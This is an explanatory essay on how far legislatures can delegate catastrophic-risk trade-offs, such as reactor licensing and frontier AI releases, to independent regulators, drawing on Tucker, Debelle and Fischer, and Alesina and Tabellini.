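# Limits on Delegating Catastrophic-Risk Trade-offs to Independent Regulators

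## What is being delegated, and to whom?

In most countries, a public regulator must approve a reactor, an airliner or a new medicine before it can go into use. The officials who decide are unelected, and legislatures have often made it hard for elected politicians to overrule or dismiss them. Every approval is a risk trade-off, in which the regulator accepts some chance of harm in return for some benefit. Lawyers, economists and political theorists disagree about how far a legislature can delegate these trade-offs to unelected officials when the possible harm is a catastrophe.

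The disagreement now extends to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which they would treat a model's severe risks as intolerable (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). The companies were free to choose the level.

### The four parts of a safety decision

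Suppose a regulator receives an application for a new type of reactor. The question of whether the reactor is safe enough contains four separate questions, and different people could answer each one.

The engineers first estimate the chance of harm, which is a hard question of fact. They study the design, model the ways it could fail, and conclude that the yearly risk of a death among the public is about 1 in 20,000, but could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 3,000. (These figures are invented.)

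Somebody then has to value the harm and the benefit. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an accident that kills 1,000 people and a yearly chance of 1 in 10 of an accident that kills one person both amount to 0.1 expected deaths a year. Many people still don't regard the two risks as equal, and no measurement will show that they are wrong. An engineer also can't calculate whose safety should count for more. Koessler and colleagues note that oil and gas facilities in the United States must meet stricter limits where schools, hospitals and prisons are nearby. That rule reflects a view about fairness.

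The range in the engineers' estimate raises the separate problem of how to act under uncertainty. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". The invented reactor's risk is below the upper limit on the best guess but above it at the pessimistic end of the range. A regulator could use the best guess, use the worst plausible case, or refuse to decide until further tests narrow the range. Two regulators with the same data and the same values could still reach different decisions.

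Finally, someone must set the stopping rule. Standard risk management is a loop: estimate the risk, compare it with a limit, add safety measures if it is too high, and estimate again. The stopping rule determines when the loop ends, in a licence or a refusal. The same reactor could satisfy one stopping rule and fail another. A flat ceiling ends the loop as soon as the estimate drops below the limit. Under the British rule for the band between the two limits, the operator must keep cutting the risk until the cost of the next measure would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit.

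An AI release has the same four parts, even if nobody has written them down. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, an AI system could help somebody malicious to obtain a biological weapon, and deploying it raises the risk of this by 0.01%. A company that deploys the system accepts that increase, even if nobody has calculated it.

### Delegation and independence

A legislature can keep some of these parts for itself and delegate others. Delegating means giving another body the power to make binding decisions. A committee of scientists that advises a minister has no delegated power, however closely the minister follows the advice, because the advice is not binding.

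The body that receives the power may be more or less exposed to politics. In *Unelected Power*, the former central banker Paul Tucker (2018) defines an independent agency as one insulated from the day-to-day politics of both elected branches of government. He gives it three attributes: control over the policy instruments that the legislature has delegated to it, job security for its policymakers, and a budget of its own, or at least one that the legislature does not vote on every year. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, an economists' commentary on Tucker's book, adds that, as a result, nobody else in government can reverse the agency's decisions within its remit.

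By this test, many agencies that Americans call independent are not. Tucker excludes the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, because Congress votes on their funding every year and so keeps leverage over them. He counts as independent the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and, in Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority, the communications regulator Ofcom and the utility regulators.

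It is more useful to place agencies on a scale of independence than to sort them into two groups. The least independent are ministries such as the US Department of Energy, whose head sits in the president's cabinet. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is close to that end. It writes rules under its own statutes, but the president has day-to-day leverage over it, which Tucker thinks gives its rules some democratic legitimacy. The SEC is near the middle. Tucker calls it semi-independent because it is exposed to each shift of opinion in Congress and tends to look to the president for protection. By convention, its chairs have also resigned when a new president takes office. Central banks are at the most independent end of the scale.

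Lawyers use a longer list of features. The Regulatory Review's *The False Dichotomy of Agency Independence* (2014) counts seven:

- protection from removal
- a fixed term
- a board in place of a single head
- a required balance between the parties
- power to conduct litigation
- authority over the agency's own budget and its communications with Congress
- power to judge cases

Some features of independence matter more than others. A board is harder for a president to influence than a single director, partly because appointing a majority of its members may take years. *Responding to the erosion of independent regulation*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, holds that no agency has every feature of independence and that none is fully insulated.

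Strength in one feature of a regulator's independence does not make up for weakness in another. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau got its money from the central bank and had almost full control over its budget, and Tucker classed it as an independent agency in 2018. But after the 2016 election, the president's budget director took over as its acting head, and policy changed sharply.

Agencies also move along the scale. In 1974 Congress split up the agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave licensing and safety standards to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with some independence from the president. Camacho (2026) reported in *How the NRC lost its independence* that by February 2026 the White House was reviewing all of the commission's draft rules and the president had fired one of its members. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*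 (2026) then struck down the job protection of another commission's members, which puts similar protections in serious doubt everywhere except the Federal Reserve. Tucker's American examples predate that ruling, and his middle group is now closer to the ministry on job security than he placed it.

### Freedom over ends and freedom over means

An agency's insulation does not indicate what it is free to decide. The standard distinction, between goal independence and instrument independence, comes from Debelle and Fischer (1994), *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* A central bank has goal independence when it may set the final aims of monetary policy, for example by deciding that steady output matters more than steady prices. It has instrument independence when it may choose the means to its aims. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand had only instrument independence, because a contract with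 the government described its goals precisely and left the method to the bank. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a given rate would have neither kind.

The distinction carries over to safety because it grew out of a trade-off. A central bank that lowers inflation faster loses more output. Germany's Bundesbank was then the model of an independent bank, yet its disinflations were expensive. Debelle and Fischer estimated that each percentage point reduction in inflation cost Germany 3.56% of GDP in lost output in the episode that began in 1981, compared with 1.83% in the American episode that began in 1980. These estimates cover a handful of recessions and cannot show that independence caused the difference. But Debelle and Fischer concluded that a bank isolated from political pressure should not choose between deeper recessions and less stable inflation, and that it needs a clear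 mandate from outside and must answer for the results. Debelle stood by this more than twenty years later in *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, citing the Bank of England, which pursues an inflation target set by the Chancellor, Britain's finance minister.

For a safety regulator, the goal is how much risk to accept for how much benefit, and the instruments include tests, inspections and licence conditions. A regulator whose statute fixed a maximum chance of death per year would, like the New Zealand central bank, be free to choose its instruments but not its goal. A regulator that had to pass every product with a given test score would have almost no freedom to choose either.

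Few statutes state their goals plainly. Congress requires "reasonable assurance of adequate protection to public health and safety" from the NRC and tells the EPA to set air standards with an "adequate margin of safety", without specifying how much is adequate. Whoever decides that sets the goal, so an agency can end up with a good deal of goal independence that nobody voted to give it. Tucker's remedy is a monitorable objective, a goal stated so that outsiders can tell whether the agency is meeting it. Such a goal is harder to write for disaster prevention than for inflation. Debelle observes that governments have left the goal of financial stability vague and defined it mostly in the negative. People agree that the 2008 financial crisis was bad, but they agree less on how much stability is enough.

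### What makes a risk catastrophic

A catastrophic risk is a small or unknown chance of very large harm, such as mass deaths. For the regulator, it differs from everyday hazards like falls or minor chemical burns in three ways.

Regulators have little or no record of catastrophic accidents to learn from. If an accident has probability *p* per plant-year, the chance of seeing none in *n* plant-years is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* reaches about 3/*p*. To show from experience alone that a risk is below 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, with the usual 95% confidence, a regulator would need about 30,000 plant-years without an accident. Aviation has far more operating experience, but its limits are also tighter. The US standard limits failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour, and a fleet flying ten million hours a year would take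 a century to reach a billion hours. Regulators therefore rely on models and expert judgement. A new type of AI model has no operating record when someone decides whether to release it, and Koessler and colleagues described estimates of AI risk in 2024 as still highly unreliable.

The harm may also be irreversible. Tucker counts policy by trial and error among the values of democracy, and it works tolerably well for most regulation. If a rule turns out too lax, people complain, and the legislature or the agency tightens it. But this correction is possible only if the first error was survivable. Courts do not fill the gap, because they tend to act late. If a president pushed the nuclear regulator into unsafe licensing, judges could review the licences only after the commission had granted them, according to The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety*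 (2026).

The losses fall largely on people outside the transaction. A utility and its customers both gain from cheap power, but a family living downwind never agreed to the risk. Legislatures can shift part of the loss back to the operator, as a 1957 US statute does by requiring nuclear operators to carry private insurance and join a common pool. Insurance pays the family only after an accident, though, and gives them no say beforehand. With AI, the people harmed can be even further removed from the transaction, since victims of a biological attack may never have used the model that helped the attacker.

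### Three kinds of threshold

A deployment threshold is the test that a product or model must pass before anyone may release or use it. For AI, companies and governments have used three measures.

The European Union's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it, exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The provider must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Crossing the threshold also brings closer scrutiny, but does not by itself bar release.

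A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. For example, a company might decide not to release a model that can give usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon until the company has added safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published such policies by mid-2024.

A risk threshold sets the probability and size of harm that count as too much. For example, a threshold could be that releasing a model must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the probability that cybercriminals cause damage above a set sum.

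Compute, capability and risk are progressively harder to measure but progressively better indicators of harm. A developer can forecast compute before training begins, and testers can probe capabilities once the model exists. Risk also depends on how many people would misuse the model, how able they are, and how well prepared the rest of society is. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company first decide how much risk is too much, then identify how a model could cause such harm, and then find the capability level at which the risk would cross the limit. In practice, the company would base its decisions mainly on capability. When they wrote, companies seemed to be skipping the first step and asking whether a capability could lead to disaster, with little attention to how likely that was.

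A capability threshold implies a level of acceptable risk, because whoever set it judged that anything below it was tolerable. If they never worked out that level, it may unintentionally differ from one danger to the next. This matters for delegation because an official who appears only to run tests may be applying someone else's unstated view of how many deaths a benefit is worth.

The writers disagree about who should state that view. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, though they are mainly comparing them with companies. Tucker, writing about banks, wants elected politicians to decide, or at least approve, how resilient the financial system should be when resilience has a long-run cost. He also makes settled public preferences one of his seven conditions for delegating to an independent agency at all. Any legislature that wants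 to delegate a catastrophic-risk trade-off faces three questions. The first is whether Tucker is right that preferences must be settled beforehand. The second is how much of a threshold it can delegate, given that estimating a risk is different from accepting it. The third is how regulators who have already held this power have used it.

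## Why give a safety decision to officials who cannot be voted out?

Voters can dismiss a minister who licenses a dangerous reactor. They lose that power when the legislature gives the decision to an independent agency, so delegation needs to benefit them in some other way. The weakest argument for delegating is that agencies know more than ministers. A better one is that lobbyists have less influence over agencies. The strongest is that an agency can keep promises that a politician would break.

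### Expertise

Few ministers could check a reactor's failure analysis, so it seems natural to leave the decision to people who can. Americans associate this view with Woodrow Wilson's reforms and Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal agencies.

Tucker thinks expertise is necessary but not sufficient to justify delegation. An independent body can publish expert advice and leave the decision to a minister. If the body estimates that releasing an AI model would add a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mass-casualty attack, and the minister releases it anyway, voters know the risk the minister accepted on their behalf.

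Britain ran monetary policy this way for about five years. After the pound left the European exchange rate mechanism in 1992, ministers still set interest rates but let the Bank of England publish its advice and its view of the economy. In the Mercatus Center interview *Paul Tucker on Central Bank Independence and Unelected Power*, Tucker recalled that the Bank's leaders used those years to show that they could be trusted with the job. A new Labour government gave the Bank the decision in 1997. Ministers already had the Bank's expertise, so any gain from giving up the decision must have come from something else.

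A regulator may also face thousands of applications, far more than a minister could read. That is a good reason to delegate the decisions, but it does not justify insulating officials from political control, because a minister can delegate the work and keep the power to overrule them.

### Protection from lobbying

A developer may stand to gain billions from an approval, while each member of the public bears a tiny part of the risk. The developer will therefore lobby hard and the public mostly won't. Unlike politicians, officials don't need donations, so they should find it easier to refuse. Alesina and Tabellini (2008), in *Bureaucrats or politicians?*, conclude that unelected officials are the better choice when vested interests have large stakes in the outcome. Money and Banking quote Tucker's banking example, in which politicians may tolerate overheated asset markets because they improve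 the public mood and ease credit to "voters and donors".

But officials have careers to think about. In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), the first part of the same study, Alesina and Tabellini assume that a senior official works hard to impress possible future employers, public or private. If the most likely employer is a company that the official regulates, this ambition could lead the official to favour the company. Job security and a separate budget block pressure that comes through politicians but do much less about pressure that comes directly from the industry, so this argument depends on the agency's other defences against capture.

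### Promises that a minister cannot keep

A credible commitment is a promise about future policy that others believe because the promiser cannot easily break it. The modern theory starts with *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), which gives the example of a government that does not want anyone to build houses on a flood plain. The government announces that it will not protect anyone who does, but once the houses are there, building dams is better than letting people drown. Builders foresee this, so they build the houses, and the government then builds the dams.

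The announced policy was the best one when the government made it but stopped being the best once people had acted, a problem economists call time inconsistency. It can arise even when the government is honest and competent. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that it arises even in a society of identical households, where nobody's interests conflict. One remedy is a rule that binds the government in advance, such as "no flood relief, period", in the wording of the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*.

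Inflation follows the same pattern. In the Mercatus Center interview, Tucker imagines a central banker who promises 2% inflation after years of 10%. Workers and employers have heard such promises before, so they agree on wages that assume 10%. The banker can then reach 2% only by causing a severe recession, and so abandons the target. Nobody gains from the extra inflation in the long run.

In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does, and whom politicians cannot overrule later. Wage bargainers know this banker would accept a recession to keep inflation down, so they settle for smaller raises and the recession becomes unnecessary. The drawback is that such a banker does less to protect jobs and output when the economy suffers a shock.

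Elections add a separate problem. A cut in interest rates brings jobs before the vote and inflation after it. Caputo (2024) points out in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that a president who controlled the Federal Reserve could overheat the economy in every election cycle. A safety decision can suffer both from this short-sightedness, which does damage even if nobody anticipates it, and from time inconsistency, which does damage because people anticipate it.

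### A release decision in numbers

Suppose releasing an AI model brings a benefit of 10 now and an expected harm of 1.5 a year for ten years, or 15 in total, leaving society worse off by 5. If an election is a year away, a minister who cares only about winning it will weigh the benefit of 10 against the 1.5 of harm expected before the election and approve the release. An agency that counts all ten years of harm will refuse it.

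The bet favors the minister. If the harm is a 1.5% chance each year of a loss of 100, the minister has a 98.5% chance of reaching the election with the benefit and no disaster.

The developer can foresee how the minister and the agency would each decide. Suppose it could spend 3 on safety work that would cut the expected harm from 15 to 5, and that it bears none of the harm itself. The minister would approve the release anyway, so the developer skips the work and society loses 5. Under the agency, the developer must do the work to get approval, so it does. Society then gains 10 − 3 − 5 = 2, which is 7 better than under the minister, and the agency has not had to refuse anything.

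The minister could try to get the same result by announcing that no model will pass without the safety work. But the developer knows that approving the finished model would still be worth 8.5 to the minister.

Looking further ahead does not always solve the problem. Suppose the expected harm is instead 9 without the safety work and 2 with it. An agency that weighs each finished model correctly will approve the unsafe one, because its benefit of 10 exceeds the harm. The developer foresees this and skips the work, so society gains 1 when it could have gained 5. This is the same problem as in the flood plain example, and insulating the agency from elections does not solve it. The agency needs either a rule against approving models that lack the safety work or Rogoff's kind of official. Officials who count harm at one and a half times its value to society would put the unsafe model's harm at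 13.5 and reject it, but would put the safer model's harm at 3 and approve it.

The extra weight these officials give to harm also leads to mistakes. Suppose another model has a benefit of 10 and a harm of 8 that nobody can reduce. The officials count the harm as 12 and reject the model, so society loses a net gain of 2.

Officials may also become biased towards refusal without anyone planning it. People blame the agency for a disaster, but they thank the developer for a useful product, and they never see the products the agency blocked. Suppose officials get all the blame and a tenth of the credit. They would refuse a model with a benefit of 20 and a harm of 15, even though releasing it would bring society a net benefit of 5.

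| Who decides | Benefit 10, harm 15 | Benefit 20, harm 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Minister who counts only the harm before the election | Counts 10 against 1.5 and approves | Counts 20 against 1.5 and approves |
| Agency that counts everything | Counts 10 against 15 and refuses | Counts 20 against 15 and approves |
| Agency with all of the blame and a tenth of the credit | Counts 1 against 15 and refuses | Counts 2 against 15 and refuses |

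When the harm is 15, society should want every release with a benefit above 15. The minister approves any release with a benefit above 1.5, while an agency that is blamed for harm approves none with a benefit below 150. The case for delegation therefore depends on which error is more likely and does more damage. That can't be calculated from these thresholds, and the evidence on over-cautious regulators has to be considered separately.

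The case for delegation also depends on the agency being able to withstand pressure. Caputo, a lawyer, wants AI companies to create internal bodies modeled on independent agencies, insulated from the profit motive as agencies are from elections. When he wrote, OpenAI's chief executive appointed the group that advised on dangerous models, and its members had no protection from removal. Caputo proposed giving them that protection, requiring board approval of appointments, and funding the group separately. OpenAI's history shows how hard it is to secure such independence. In November 2023 its board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but within days he was back and the board was being replaced. A government's commitment is equally fragile if a president can dismiss the regulators.

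### What politicians and officials work for

The agency in the middle row of the table is an ideal. Whether real officials behave like it depends on what they want, which is the subject of Alesina and Tabellini's first paper. In their model, a policymaker has a single task and the result is

*y* = *θ* + *a* + *ε*,

where *θ* is the policymaker's ability, *a* is effort and *ε* is luck. The public sees only *y*. Effort is costly, and the policymaker chooses how much to make before knowing their own ability.

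An official wants to look able. Observers use the result to estimate the official's ability, so every improvement in the result helps. A politician wants to be re-elected, which happens if the result beats what voters would expect from an average replacement. Doing better than that earns the politician nothing more. Each of them works until the cost of a little more effort, *C*′(*a*), equals the reward for it:

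- for the official, *C*′(*a*) = *σ*θ² / (*σ*θ² + *σ*ε²)
- for the politician, *C*′(*a*) = 1 / √(2π(*σ*θ² + *σ*ε²))

Here *σ*θ² is the variance of ability and *σ*ε² is the variance of luck. (Alesina and Tabellini set the market value of talent and the value of office both to 1.)

If ability varies widely, the result reveals more about the official's ability, so the official works harder. The politician works less hard, because the election depends more on how able the politician turns out to be. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that officials are better at technical tasks where ability is uncertain, and politicians are better at tasks where effort matters more. Officials can have this advantage without being more able than politicians, because they have a stronger incentive to appear able.

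This argument from expertise is better than the traditional one because it holds even if experts publish their advice. It is still a stronger reason to let officials estimate a risk than to let them decide whether to accept it. Alesina and Tabellini admit that some decisions, such as those in foreign policy, are hard but not technical, and that politicians usually make these themselves.

The same paper also has a result about fairness. A politician dividing a cake among three voters needs only two votes, so two voters get half each and the third gets nothing. In a safety decision, the third voter could be the family living downwind of the reactor. Voters who do not yet know which of the three they will be should prefer an official, as long as the official can be told to be fair and trusted to obey. Tucker disagrees and would leave big choices about distribution to elected politicians. The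 model partly supports him, because an official with an arbitrary idea of fair division can be worse for cautious voters than a politician who always satisfies two out of three.

In their second paper, from 2008, Alesina and Tabellini conclude that politicians are preferable "if there is uncertainty about social preferences and flexibility is valuable". This is the finding that matters most for catastrophic risk. The single-task model of 2007 cannot produce it, because everyone in that model knows what society wants. The 2007 paper's preview of the result mentions flexibility but not uncertain preferences, and adds the condition that time inconsistency is unlikely to matter.

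The result follows from how officials and politicians are rewarded. Officials succeed by meeting goals set in advance, so they still have every reason to pursue those goals if the public changes its mind. Politicians, by contrast, have to satisfy what voters want on election day.

A decision to release a frontier AI model seems to meet the conditions for delegating to an agency as well as those for leaving the decision to a minister. Developers have large stakes in it and will anticipate the regulator's behaviour, which favours an agency. But a minister may be the better choice because the public has had little time to form a view and may want to change course quickly. The two papers do not explain how to weigh these considerations against each other. Tucker's condition of settled preferences addresses that question.

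### From inflation to disasters

Tucker expects central bankers to care about their reputations for delivering what the legislature asked for, even if they are not unusually virtuous. He thinks this works because everyone can check whether they delivered. A new inflation figure comes out every month, and if it is far from 2%, the bank has to explain why.

A Federal Reserve governor has a 14-year term, long enough to be judged on 168 monthly economic figures. A safety regulator's record over the same period gives much less evidence. Suppose a careful regulator allows a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year and a careless one allows 1 in 100. An observer who starts out thinking the two types are equally likely, and then sees 14 years without a disaster, should put the chance that the regulator is careful at only 53%, so a careless regulator can retire with a good reputation. If a disaster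 happens in the first year instead, the estimate should drop to 9%, even though careful regulators are sometimes unlucky.

A reputation based only on disasters therefore gives officials poor incentives. They get almost no reward for years of careful work and a severe penalty for an event they will probably never see. They may become careless because the penalty is unlikely, or refuse too much because no one will trace a disaster to a refusal.

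In the model, rare disasters mean a large *σ*ε because the result depends mostly on luck. Alesina and Tabellini say that this weakens both kinds of policymaker and gives no reason to prefer the politician. But their formulas give the politician the stronger incentive when luck dominates. If *σ*θ is 1 and luck plays no part, the reward for extra effort is 1 for the official and 0.40 for the politician. If *σ*ε rises to 5, the rewards fall to about 0.04 for the official and 0.08 for the politician. The exact numbers mean little, because the model assumes that luck follows a bell curve and disasters don't. However, the official's advantage disappears when observers can't learn from results, because it depends on their ability to do so.

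Alesina and Tabellini offer a partial solution. Other professionals also judge an official's work, and they can assess more than the final result. Nuclear engineers, for example, can find errors in a licence review without waiting for a meltdown. This works only if the agency publishes its reasoning and there are enough experts who depend on neither the agency nor the industry. Tucker also asks for such a community, and he observes that macroeconomics has plenty of independent experts but some other fields do not.

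The analogy between controlling inflation and preventing disasters already weakens with bank supervision, which lies between the two. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* treats regulating banks' safety as one of three leading examples of the commitment problem, so the case for an independent supervisor is strong. But supervisors say they cannot publish a bank's condition, so nobody can check their work until a bank has failed. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime and considers it inconsistent with democratic values. He suggests a limit on how often society is willing to expect a crisis. This would at least give the supervisor a stated target, but no single term of office would be long enough to show whether the supervisor had met it.

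The other half of the mechanism, credibility, applies better to safety agencies. Wage bargainers had to believe that the central bank would be strict, and developers have to believe the same of a safety agency. Developers can learn this quickly from a refusal or a demand for more tests, without any disaster. So an agency can make a government's threats credible even when the public can't tell whether it has chosen the right level of strictness. This is a reason to trust an agency more with enforcing a threshold than with choosing one.

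### Doubts about the central bank itself

Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, doubts that the argument still holds even for central banks. In a 2017 exchange with Tucker, he said independence rested on the problem of time inconsistency and on monetary policy having little political content. He argued that inflation was by then too low, so the danger that politicians would create too much of it seemed less relevant. Monetary policy had also become entangled with exchange rates, government budgets and the allocation of credit. Summers thought independence at least needed to be reconsidered and might no longer be justifiable in its existing form.

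Tucker replied that the commitment problem involves more than the temptation to inflate. He argued that after 2008, elected politicians would have struggled to provide enough stimulus, because low interest rates angered savers, who vote in large numbers. If politicians had tried, people would have suspected them of planning to inflate away the government's debt. He also argued on constitutional grounds that the elected executive should not control the money supply, because whoever controls it can tax people through inflation without asking the legislature.

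Inflation surged again from 2021, which weakened Summers's premise. His objection still matters for safety, because an institution designed to correct one bias needs reviewing when the bias changes. An agency created to resist reckless approvals may be the wrong one if the main danger becomes the loss of useful products. Tucker's constitutional argument is also hard to apply to safety, since a minister who licenses reactors does not gain a power to tax by doing so.

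A commitment problem also cannot justify independence on its own. Tucker himself says that most of government has such problems. Tax policy is full of them, as Alesina and Tabellini note, yet countries almost never give it to an independent agency. The Business Council of Australia proposed in 1999 that such an agency set taxes within limits chosen by the legislature.

### Blame

Politicians also have self-interested reasons to delegate. A minister who hands a dangerous decision to an agency can blame the agency if it goes wrong. Alesina and Tabellini found that the tasks politicians would choose to delegate generally differ from those society would want them to delegate.

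Politicians can create a good institution out of self-interest. Tucker thinks Labour made the Bank of England independent partly to protect itself, because voters did not trust the left with monetary policy and the right hoped to benefit from the left's mistakes. He adds that such an arrangement lasts only if the public also gains from it, as it did when investors stopped demanding extra interest to cover the risk of inflation.

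Delegation may work less well in safety regulation. A minister who delegates to escape blame has good reason to claim credit for a new power station and leave the agency to answer for an accident. The agency's officials then face the incentives in the bottom row of the table and will tend to refuse releases that society should want.

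## Must public preferences be settled before power is delegated?

Tucker thinks the public must agree on what it wants before power is delegated to an independent agency. In his view, insulated officials are useful because they keep to an agreed goal that politicians would abandon. His critics reply that the public rarely agrees on a goal precise enough for this, and that working out what the public wants is part of an agency's job.

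### Tucker's conditions

Money and Banking reprint the seven conditions from *Unelected Power*. A legislature should give a task to an independent agency only after wide public debate, and only if:

1. The legislature can state the goal.
2. People's preferences are reasonably stable, and the problem is a major cost to society.
3. Politicians would find it hard to stick to a settled policy.
4. There is good reason to expect the agency's tools to work, and there are experts outside the agency who can judge its results.
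5. The agency won't have to make big choices about who gains and who loses, or about society's values, and won't shift the balance of political power.
6. The legislature's committees are able to oversee the agency and, separately, to judge whether the whole arrangement is working.
7. Society can give officials enough esteem that they will stick to the goal in order to keep it.

The condition about tools can rule out some uses of a tool while allowing others. In the Mercatus Center interview, Tucker said that regulators know a bank with more capital is less likely to fail, but don't know how much a higher capital requirement would slow lending the following year. On that reasoning, an agency may use capital rules to make banks safer but not to fine-tune the credit cycle.

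For tasks that pass, Tucker adds rules on how to delegate. Legislators should set an objective that outsiders can monitor and the public can broadly understand, and if they set several, they should rank them in strict order of priority. A committee should make decisions by vote. Its members should have equal votes and long, staggered terms, and no single politician should be able to fill it with allies. The agency should publish the principles it will follow when it uses its discretion. The law should also state in advance what happens if the agency reaches the limit of its powers in a disaster.

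A precise objective constrains politicians as well as officials. When an agency's mandate is vague, a president who picks its head more or less picks its policy. Tucker wants new officials at an independent agency to inherit their predecessors' objective, so that policy does not change with each appointment.

### How a vague aim undermines the agency

Legislators who disagree about how safe reactors should be can still pass a law by agreeing on a word like "adequate", which each side can read in its own way, and leaving the agency to deal with the disagreement. A reviewer of Tucker's book in The American Interest gives the example of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which Congress created in 2008 to oversee the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The agency was to extend home ownership, limit losses and protect the financial system. These goals conflict, and in the reviewer's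 view Congress had merely moved the conflict to the agency.

Tucker sat on the Bank of England's nine-member Monetary Policy Committee for over a decade. He recalls that members argued about the economic outlook but never about the objective, which the government had set at 2% inflation. If two members voted differently, they had made different forecasts, and later figures would show whose was closer.

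Suppose nine reactor commissioners are told only to ensure "adequate" safety, and they approve, by five votes to four, a design with an estimated yearly risk of 1 in 20,000. The four dissenters may believe that the engineers have underestimated the risk, or they may accept the estimate but consider the risk too high. If a legislative committee summons the chair, the chair can defend almost any level of risk as adequate. A legislator who would have set a different limit can disagree but can't show that the chair has failed.

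Tucker argues in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that the desire for esteem can't discipline officials in this situation, because nobody knows what they promised to deliver. Tucker adds that voters can't remove the officials either. If independent commissioners set too lax a limit, only a new statute will change it. Tucker fears that people who can't vote out those who let them down will slowly lose trust in the whole system of government.

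His objection applies even when the officials choose well. American antitrust statutes are vague, and the courts long treated any merger that created a large enough market share as illegal in itself. Between the 1960s and the 1980s they moved to a test favoured by Chicago School economists, based on whether a merger will raise prices and reduce output. At Chatham House, Tucker called the new test "pretty good" but complained that the courts had made a change with such large effects on American business without a debate in Congress.

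The bar on big choices about distribution and values follows from the same worry, and Tucker applies it to choices but not to side effects. The Bank of England's large bond purchases after the financial crisis pushed up asset prices and probably made the rich richer, but he doesn't think officials set out to favour one group over another. Lending to revive a particular region would favour one deliberately. Similarly, a nuclear regulator that applies one limit everywhere will affect some families more than others as a side effect, but if it accepts a higher risk in the countryside to spare a city, it has chosen whose safety counts for more. And if the legislature never sets a limit, the regulator decides how many lives to risk for cheaper electricity, which is a choice about values even if every family faces the same danger.

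### Financial stability and the environment

Tucker's standard example of settled preferences is financial stability. He says nobody apart from a few hedge funds wants high and volatile inflation, and nobody wants more or deeper financial crises. His standard example of unsettled preferences is environmental policy. When the first Trump administration weakened the EPA's rules, many Americans were furious and wished the agency had been independent, but many others were pleased, and not only people in big business.

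Tucker's comparison is less fair than it looks, because he asks whether anyone wants the harm in finance, but whether people agree on the policy for the environment. Hardly anyone wants smog or oil spills either, and people don't agree on bank policy any more than on the EPA's. For example, banks and their critics disagree about how much capital banks need.

His contrast makes more sense for inflation. Nobody gains from high inflation in the long run, so once people agree that it is bad, they have more or less agreed on the aim and only have to decide how fast to bring it down. Pollution and reactor risk, however, come with lasting benefits, such as cheap power and jobs. Two people can dislike meltdowns equally and still disagree about whether to license a reactor. Banking falls somewhere in between. A product that carries a risk of catastrophe belongs with pollution and reactor risk, since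 nobody would apply to release it if it had no benefit.

### How much agreement is enough?

"Settled" could mean that people agree a harm is bad, or that they agree how it ranks against the benefits, for instance that avoiding a meltdown comes before cheap power. In the most demanding sense, it would mean that they agree on a rate of exchange, such as $10 million of benefit for each expected death.

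Tucker's argument requires more than agreement that the harm is bad. All nine commissioners in the example think meltdowns are bad, but that doesn't make their split any easier to judge.

Tucker wants multiple objectives to be lexicographic, meaning that a lower-ranked objective matters only when the options are equal on the higher-ranked one. Britain's central bank has such a mandate. It must pursue price stability and, subject to that, support a healthy economy. But ranking safety strictly above everything else would forbid every reactor, because not building one always avoids some risk. A usable ranking must include a limit on risk, so the legislature needs a number of some kind. Designs whose risk is below the limit can then be compared on cost.

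That number need not be an exchange rate between money and lives. Suppose two plants apply for licences. Each year, Plant A would bring benefits worth $1 million and cause 0.2 expected deaths, while Plant B would bring benefits worth $20 million and cause 0.5 expected deaths.

| What the legislature orders | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse any plant above 0.3 expected deaths a year | Approve | Refuse |
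| Count each expected death as a loss of $10 million | Refuse | Approve |
| Weigh benefits against harms; officials put a death at $3 million | Approve | Approve |
| Weigh benefits against harms; officials put a death at $50 million | Refuse | Refuse |

Outsiders can check whether an agency has obeyed the limit or the $10 million rate. Nobody can show that the officials in the bottom two rows disobeyed, even though they reached opposite decisions in both cases. A legislature therefore needs to supply a rate only if it wants the agency to weigh the benefit of each plant. If it sets a limit instead, the agency can ignore the benefits, but it will approve some plants that provide little benefit relative to the deaths they cause.

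The public doesn't have to agree on the number either. Parliament ordered the Bank of England to pursue price stability and told ministers to set the inflation target, which they put at 2%. Few voters can have had a firm preference between 2% and 3%. But they wanted inflation to be low, and Tucker says that if ministers had chosen 10%, someone could have taken them to court. Public agreement limited the choice to a narrow range, and elected politicians picked a figure within it. The US Federal Reserve, by contrast, picked its own 2% target. Tucker approves of the figure but thinks the Fed should have encouraged more public debate about it, because voters learned nothing from its private conversations with members of Congress.

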